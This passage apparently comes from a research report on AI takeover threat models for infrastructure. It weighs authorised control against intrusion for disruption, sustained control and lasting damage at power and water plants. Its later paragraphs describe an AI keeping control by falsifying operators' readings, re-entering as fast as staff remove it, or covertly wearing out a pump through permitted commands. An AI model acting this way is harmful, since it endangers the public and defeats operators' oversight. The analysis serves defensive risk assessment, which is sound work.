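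Whether this would threaten a grid depends on how much power is involved. Analysts thought the Polish grid could have coped without the wind and solar farms that attackers hit, but European experts warn in a report that hackers who controlled a large number of inverters could destabilise the electricity network (Boero, 2026, *Des pirates pourraient éteindre des milliers de panneaux solaires à distance*).

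Skilled attackers already look for such shortcuts. Lumen found that Volt Typhoon repeatedly attacked central management systems, which give access to many of an organisation's computers or to its customers' networks, using at least four previously unknown flaws. Authorised control therefore has an advantage in scale only where no such shortcut exists or where defenders protect it well. When a utility puts its equipment on a shared platform, both misuse and intrusion could do more harm, whether or not an AI runs the platform. The shared platform also gives defenders a single place to cut the connection, as long as the sites can run without it.

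### When authorised control stops mattering

For brief disruption, authorisation already matters little at plants with exposed controllers. Causing an hour's outage takes only a moment of access, so *v* is close to 1, and attackers with ordinary skills have shown that *p* can be high at such sites. The July attacks on American waterworks and the supermarket attacks suggest that attackers can disrupt hundreds of sites when they share a weakness. At a well-defended plant, authorisation would stop mattering for disruption only once an AI could reliably get from the internet to the controllers past active defenders, which no published test has shown. To cause repeated outages, an AI would also need to keep finding new targets, since each attack prompts owners to close the route it used.

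Permission matters most for sustained control. An intruder would have to keep its access after staff had noticed it, or keep them from noticing while it ran the process in a state they had not chosen. Volt Typhoon's years of access do not count as sustained control, because the group was not known to be running anything. Authorisation would stop mattering here if staff could not run the plant by hand and an AI could either return as fast as they removed it or falsify all the readings they relied on. To control plants across a whole region, it would have to do this at many sites at once. Until then, even an AI that can break in almost anywhere would gain a great deal from being the system that operators depend on.

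Lasting damage is an intermediate case. An intruder may need only a few minutes to cause it, so early removal is less of an obstacle than it is to sustained control. But the intruder needs to know which action would break something, and a failed experiment may alert the staff before it finds out. Authorised control stops mattering for damage once an AI can learn this from stolen files, a good simulation or unnoticed experiments, and can then reach the equipment reliably. It also matters less where hard-wired interlocks prevent the damage whoever sends the command. Even then, an authorised AI would keep one advantage, because it could wear out a pump over a year by starting and stopping it more often than necessary, with every command inside the permitted range.
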